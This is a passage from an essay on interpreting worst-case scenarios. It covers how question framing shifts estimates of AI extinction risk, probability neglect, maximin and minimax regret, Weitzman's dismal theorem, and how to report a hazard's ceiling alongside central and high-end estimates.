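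The institute then asked members of the same group again in a different way. It showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They had to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | First survey | With examples and "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5 percent | 1 in 15 million |
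| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. With a world population of eight billion, the higher median implies 400 million expected deaths and the lower one about 530. If an analyst used these answers to turn a damage bound into an expected toll, the result would depend more on the questionnaire than on the danger.

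The second set of answers isn't necessarily better. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained, its research director said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. The first answers could have been just as imprecise. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as an optimist about AI before putting the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

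The institute had changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that the "1 in X" form can itself cause errors, because some people go by the size of X and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. It recommends giving the same probability in more than one form.

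Examples don't always lower people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little, but questions like this have known answers, unlike questions about human extinction, so researchers can use them to find out which methods make people more accurate.

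Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reports a similar problem in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. He found that the design of a question gives people an uninformative default answer and that their stated beliefs depend on this default, even when they have a financial reason to answer honestly.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Audience members answered by choosing from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent. AI researchers who typed their own numbers in answer to a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The ranges may explain part of the gap, but the audience's choice to attend an event about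 the danger probably matters more.

### Ignoring rare dangers

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as if it were zero. Sunstein counted this as probability neglect too. He noted that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as memories fade.

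Both mistakes can occur in the same group. In a laboratory experiment, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) sold insurance against unlikely losses, and the bids fell into two clusters. Some people offered nothing, while others offered far more than the expected loss. Few people in such a group bid close to the average, which is a reason for caution about experiments that report only a mean or a median, including those on shocks and arsenic.

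How people learn about a risk greatly affects whether they take it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues had 100 students choose between gambles. In one problem, they chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked, saw a sample outcome each time, and then made one choice that counted. The gamble was taken by 36 percent of those who read the odds and 72 percent of those who learned by sampling.

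The main reason was that the students took few samples, typically about seven from each button. The chance of never seeing a one-in-ten loss in seven tries is 48 percent, so about half of the students would never have seen the loss. A 2018 review of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people confirmed that people choose differently when the odds are described to them than when they learn them from experience. It found that small samples were the largest cause, though some difference remained without them.

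Real disasters are far rarer than one in ten. If a type of plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, someone who works at one for 40 years has a 96 percent chance of never seeing one. Nearly everyone at such plants will conclude from experience that accidents don't happen. A published worst case can correct this by describing what they haven't seen, but it may lead readers to overestimate how likely an accident is, especially if it doesn't give the odds.

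### Officials and expert analysts

Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many of these analysts used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension with an invasion, so the added detail more than tripled the estimate.

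In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar mistake by doctors. They asked 103 physicians which symptoms to expect in particular patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 percent ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

Training therefore doesn't protect people from the effect of detail, at least when they answer a short question alone. Analysts who write a safety case have more time, use explicit models and can ask colleagues to check their work. These advantages may correct the error, but the experiments didn't test them.

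There is even less evidence on whether professionals neglect probability or change their estimates when the form of the question changes. The shock, medicine and arsenic studies are weak evidence about regulators, who compare hazards for a living. When Karger spoke in 2024, his institute had not yet tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate 750-fold.

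Professionals have misread worst cases too, but often for reasons that these experiments don't cover. Senior EPA officials usually had no better number, so they weren't ignoring one, and the label "business as usual" misled many readers of RCP8.5. But the British planners who treated the SARS outbreak as the worst that a new disease could do made the same kind of error as Hertwig's students, who judged a gamble by the few outcomes they had seen.

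## Deciding what to do about the gap

People who read a worst case correctly still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a hazard could kill a million people but will probably kill a few hundred. Preparing for a million deaths may cost more than it saves, but preparing for only a few hundred leaves people exposed to the catastrophe. The rules that philosophers, economists and politicians have proposed for such choices differ mainly in how much weight they give to probability.

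### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it.

The economist John Harsanyi thought the maximin rule absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he wrote that anyone who lived by it could never cross a street. He also imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job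 is.

The example assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying if he stays in New York. If a taxi might kill him there, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives him no reason to prefer either. So the result of applying maximin depends on which possibilities he counts, and he can't leave out the taxi without making some judgement about probability.

Rawls proposed maximin only under three conditions, which Sunstein (2024) sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for any gain beyond what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threats must be "realistic". In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B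 to either winning $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would happily give up the chance of an extra $50.

Few public decisions are that easy. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could meet the conditions, and the social theorist Jon Elster had made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein finds the crop and nuclear examples badly out of date. He doubts that the crops meet the second condition, because a ban could deprive very poor people of cheap food. He raises the same objection about climate change, because cutting emissions as fast as possible would make energy much more expensive.

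Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where it does about as well as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Sunstein replies that this average is unavailable to someone who has no probabilities. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser would lose by avoiding it. He gives an example with two options, which is easiest to follow if both depend on the same event:

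| Option | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −5 |
| Second | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favours the first option, because its worst outcome is −5 and the second's is −6. Minimax regret favours the second. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that people sometimes confuse the two rules, but minimax regret compares each outcome with the best that was achievable in the circumstances. The first option can fall short of that best by 5, and the second by only 1. Expected value also favours the second option if the chance of things going well is more than one in six, and someone may be confident of that without being able to name the exact chance. But if the difference between −5 and −6 is somebody's life, one point is too small a difference to represent it, and the first option may be better.

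Maximin also works badly when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces a long list of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other hazards that are less severe but still very bad and up to 90 percent likely. If the society spends all it can on the first catastrophe, it has nothing left for the rest.

Some philosophers doubt that any single precautionary rule is adequate. *There is no core to precaution* argues that the varied practices of navigators fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier impossibility results against precautionary rules to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, where defenders of these rules expected them to work best.

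### The one percent doctrine

Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, learned that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". Jeremy Waldron quotes the remark in the London Review of Books, from a book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

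A one percent chance of a nuclear attack deserves a large response. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000. But suppose the only way to prevent it would kill 5,000 people. That would be worth doing if the attack were certain, but at one percent it would kill five times as many people as it could be expected to save. The doctrine also gives no way to set priorities, because it treats a one percent threat and a 90 percent threat alike.

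Waldron applies the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance well above one percent, so under the doctrine they had to act. Iraq had no such weapons, and Waldron wrote in 2008 that the war had killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. A sound rule can still lead to a bad result, so this outcome alone doesn't refute the doctrine. The doctrine is flawed because it left the war's likely harms out of the decision.

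In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) made this objection to worst-case thinking in general. He wrote that such thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation, demands impossible proof that a disaster can't happen, and rewards ignorance, since people can imagine more when they know less. It can also support either side of an argument. A new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power. Planes that fly near volcanic ash might crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs won't reach transplant patients in time.

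Schneier is right to criticize people who consider the worst case on only one side. His criticism is weaker against someone who compares the worst cases on both sides, as maximin requires, because a melted core and a power shortage are not equally bad. Schneier would instead estimate the risks, which helps only if the estimates are good. Kent, whose test for extinction risks is much stricter than most, also accepted that avoiding a risk has downsides.

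### Sunstein's proposals

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) sought a course between panic and neglect, and wanted officials to consider both how bad a harm would be and how likely it was. In a passage quoted by City Journal, he wrote that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200. Both risks have an expected toll of 100 deaths.

He also wanted officials to count "substitute risks", the dangers that a precaution creates or increases. For example, while a regulator tests a new drug for rare side effects, patients go on dying of the disease the drug treats.

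In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argued that expected deaths are not always enough to decide how to respond to a risk. He proposed special precautions against catastrophes and a separate principle for irreversible harms. Under that principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely such a harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

Suppose a town would gain $10 million by building over a spring. There is a 10 percent chance that the spring feeds the local wells, in which case building would also do $60 million of permanent damage. Building now is worth $4 million on average. A survey would show whether the spring feeds the wells, and would cost $1 million, including the delay. There is a 90 percent chance that the town could then build safely, so surveying first is worth $8 million on average after its cost, which is better than building now.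 If the survey and delay cost more than $5 million, building now would be better.

Waldron's main complaint about the book was that it said too little about who bears the losses. Sunstein measures a loss by what people would pay to avoid it, and poor people can pay less. When he defended the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, he counted only American costs and benefits, though he acknowledged that this might be morally wrong. Waldron's complaint is fair, because a sum of costs and benefits is the same whether the benefits go to the people in danger or to somebody else. A decision-maker has to consider separately who receives them.

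### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for a few dangers, including climate change, the expected loss may be too unstable to guide a decision. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose economists believe that future growth follows a bell curve but have to estimate its width from past data. The true curve may be wider than they think, which would make extreme outcomes more likely. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails.

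Weitzman then made the common assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Far enough into the tail, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything to avoid the danger.

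Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and he capped losses by setting a minimum level of consumption, which stands for death or the end of civilisation. He derived this floor from λ, the value people place on survival as a multiple of their consumption. With a typical degree of risk aversion, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, so the floor is about 1 percent. But λ might be 1,000 or more for a whole civilisation, and the floor would then be 0.1 percent or lower.

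As with the death tolls of wars, the effect of moving the cap depends on the tail. With the same degree of risk aversion, a fall in consumption to a tenth of its present level does 9 units of harm, a fall to a hundredth does 99, and a fall to a thousandth does 999. If the cap is at a hundredth, a fall to a thousandth also counts as 99 units. Suppose a fall to a tenth has a 1 percent chance. The table shows how much the expected harm from these three outcomes rises if the cap moves from a hundredth of present consumption to a thousandth:

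| Each further tenfold fall is | Expected harm, cap at a hundredth | Expected harm, cap at a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 times rarer | 0.53 | 1.53 |

In the last row, the choice of cap changes the answer almost threefold, and nobody has a good way to choose it.

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem held only under special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If harm has no upper limit, as Weitzman assumed, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. No society would do that, so the harm must have a finite limit.

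Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1 percent of the ten-year periods he examined, which is surprisingly often. But larger falls became rarer quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because each of those countries could still trade with, or get help from, a largely intact world.

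For climate change, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling the CO₂ in the air could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had assumed a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, though Weitzman himself called that figure "wildly uncertain". But Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already pointed out that a limit on warming would not usefully limit the damage. He agreed that the infinite expected loss had to be removed, but objected that the large finite number that replaced it would still depend on how an economist chose to cut off the tail of the distribution.

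Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't make cost-benefit analysis useless, and Weitzman seems right that the results of such an analysis can depend on an arbitrary cap. Nordhaus suggested a way to check whether a particular result does. Suppose a city plans to ban building within 100 metres of a fault, based on every earthquake with at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Its engineers can repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes hardly matter. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on events that nobody can estimate well, and the city should know that before it decides.

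Nordhaus also noted that a possible catastrophe matters to a decision only if the decision can change how likely or how harmful it is. If no affordable defence could stop the largest asteroids, their probability is irrelevant to how much the world should spend on stopping smaller ones.

### Accounting for the gap

An analyst can often learn more by breaking down the gap between the ceiling and the likely toll than by arguing about either number. Suppose a store holds enough of a chemical for 10 million lethal doses. An accident releases 10 percent of it, or a million doses. Of these, 0.1 percent reach people, so 1,000 people each receive a lethal dose. Doctors save half of them, and the other 500 die.

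The toll is 20,000 times lower than the ceiling. The table shows where the reduction comes from, and what happens if the analyst is completely wrong about one factor:

| Factor | Assumed value | Reduction in the toll | Deaths if this factor alone is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock that escapes | 10% | 10-fold | 5,000 |
| Share of the release that reaches people | 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 500,000 |
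| Share of those exposed who go untreated | 50% | 2-fold | 1,000 |

The second factor, delivery, accounts for most of the gap, so evidence about it is usually the most useful. If the share that escapes could be from 5 to 20 percent, the toll ranges from 250 to 1,000. If the share that reaches people could be from 0.01 to 1 percent, the toll ranges from 50 to 5,000. The owner would probably learn more by releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring where it goes than by paying for another study of the tanks. But if engineers have already measured a factor well, a new study of it would change little, however large the factor is.

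A small chance of being wrong about delivery can double the expected toll. Suppose the analyst is 99 percent sure of the 0.1 percent figure but sees a 1 percent chance that the gas stays near the ground and 10 percent of it reaches people. That second case would kill 50,000, so it adds 500 to the expected toll, about as much as the first case contributes. If the chance of the second case is 10 percent instead, the expected toll is 5,450.

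The factors may also affect each other. If the hospital can treat only 500 people and 10,000 receive a lethal dose, 9,500 die instead of 5,000. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes a similar effect in Lombardy and New York in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 filled the hospitals and displaced other patients.

A single cause can also make several factors worse at once. Suppose one accident in ten involves a fire, which ruptures more tanks, spreads the gas further and blocks the roads to the hospital:

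| | No fire (9 in 10) | Fire (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that escapes | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Share of the release that reaches people | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Share untreated | 45% | 95% | 50% |
| Deaths | about 110 | about 29,000 | about 3,000 |

Each factor has the same average as before, but the average toll is about six times higher than 500. Multiplying the averages gives the right average toll only if the factors vary independently. Levenson and Rahn's reactor forecast failed for a similar reason. A single explosion at Chernobyl defeated several barriers at once.

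### What to report

The ceiling alone would frighten people who live near the store, and the figure of 500 would mislead them, since it is neither the typical toll nor the average. A useful report gives the ceiling, a high-end estimate and a central estimate, each with its probability, and explains what would have to be true for the ceiling to be reached. If an accident of some kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the report might contain this table:

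| Figure | Deaths | Probability | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (median) | 110 | 9 in 10 accidents, or about 1 in 1,100 a year | A leak without a fire |
| Central estimate (mean) | 3,000 | An average over all accidents, equal to about 3 deaths a year | |
| High-end estimate | 29,000 | 1 in 10 accidents, or 1 in 10,000 a year | A fire ruptures the tanks and blocks the roads |
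| Ceiling | 10 million | Below 1 in 10,000 a year, with no basis for a closer figure | The whole stock escapes, every lethal dose reaches a different person, and nobody gets treatment |

The last column lets readers check the ceiling. If only 200,000 people live close enough for the gas to reach them, the ceiling is 200,000 and the report should give that figure. Officials can also use the column to watch for changes. If the owner builds flats next to the store or the hospital closes, they know which estimates to revise.

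The report should admit where a probability is little more than a guess. Weitzman urged economists to tell policymakers how much their results depended on subjective judgements about extremes, and to show how those results changed under many assumptions. He thought that leaving out unlikely catastrophes to get a clear-cut answer would damage economists' credibility. But he added that the worst extremes would probably never happen, and a report on a worst case should say so too.

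### When to act on the maximum

Acting on the maximum makes sense if the precaution is cheap. Suppose the owner of the store can install sprinklers that prevent the fire for $50,000 a year, and a regulator values each life saved at $10 million. The sprinklers are worth buying if they save an average of at least 0.005 lives a year. Since the fire would kill 29,000 people, they meet that threshold if the chance of the fire is above 1 in 5.8 million a year. The owner should therefore buy them even if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is hundreds of times too high.

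This calculation uses the high-end estimate. If it used the ceiling of 10 million deaths instead, the same sprinklers would seem worth buying even if the chance were 1 in 2 billion a year, and almost any precaution could pass the test. Many cheap precautions can also be expensive in total.

Sunstein recommends a related method, break-even analysis, when analysts know the range of a benefit but not the odds within it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt the rule. The method fails when the range extends from far below the cost to far above it.

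Irreversible harm is another good reason to take the maximum seriously, because people can't correct their mistake after seeing how bad things get. Weitzman estimated that about 70 percent of the CO₂ that people add to the air is still there after ten years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. If the climate turns out to respond strongly, cutting emissions then will not quickly undo the warming. But precautions can be irreversible too. A country that dismantles an industry may not be able to rebuild it, so the value of being able to change course counts both for and against precautions.

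Against an adversary, the worst case may be the one to expect. Maximin makes sense in a zero-sum game because the opponent is trying to bring about the worst outcome. The same holds for much of a security system, but a defender who assumes that every step of an attack will succeed will overspend, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest.

The hardest case is a possible catastrophe for which nobody has a trustworthy probability. Some economists deny that such cases exist, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his dogs' choices also imply probabilities, and nobody would base a regulation on those. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that the probability is between, say, 1 and 5 percent, and even a credible upper limit is enough to bound the expected damage.

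When regulators can't do even that, Sunstein considers maximin most reasonable if one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes another argument, from the economists Grant and Quiggin. If people understand one option well, the other depends on "unknown unknowns", and most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. This argument depends on the claim about surprises, which seems more plausible for an untested chemical than for a new medicine that has already done well in trials.

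People's reasons for acting on a worst case also determine when they should stop. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who act on worst cases because they lack precise probabilities from people who would give bad outcomes extra weight even if they knew the odds. If good evidence shows that a catastrophe is very unlikely, the first group should relax its precautions, while the second may reasonably keep some.

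*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the worst case for artificial intelligence (AI) would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat, and cites Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Sunstein agrees that strong protective measures can be reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, but warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. The principle can therefore justify some regulation of AI, but regulators still have to work out what each measure would sacrifice and how much danger it would remove.
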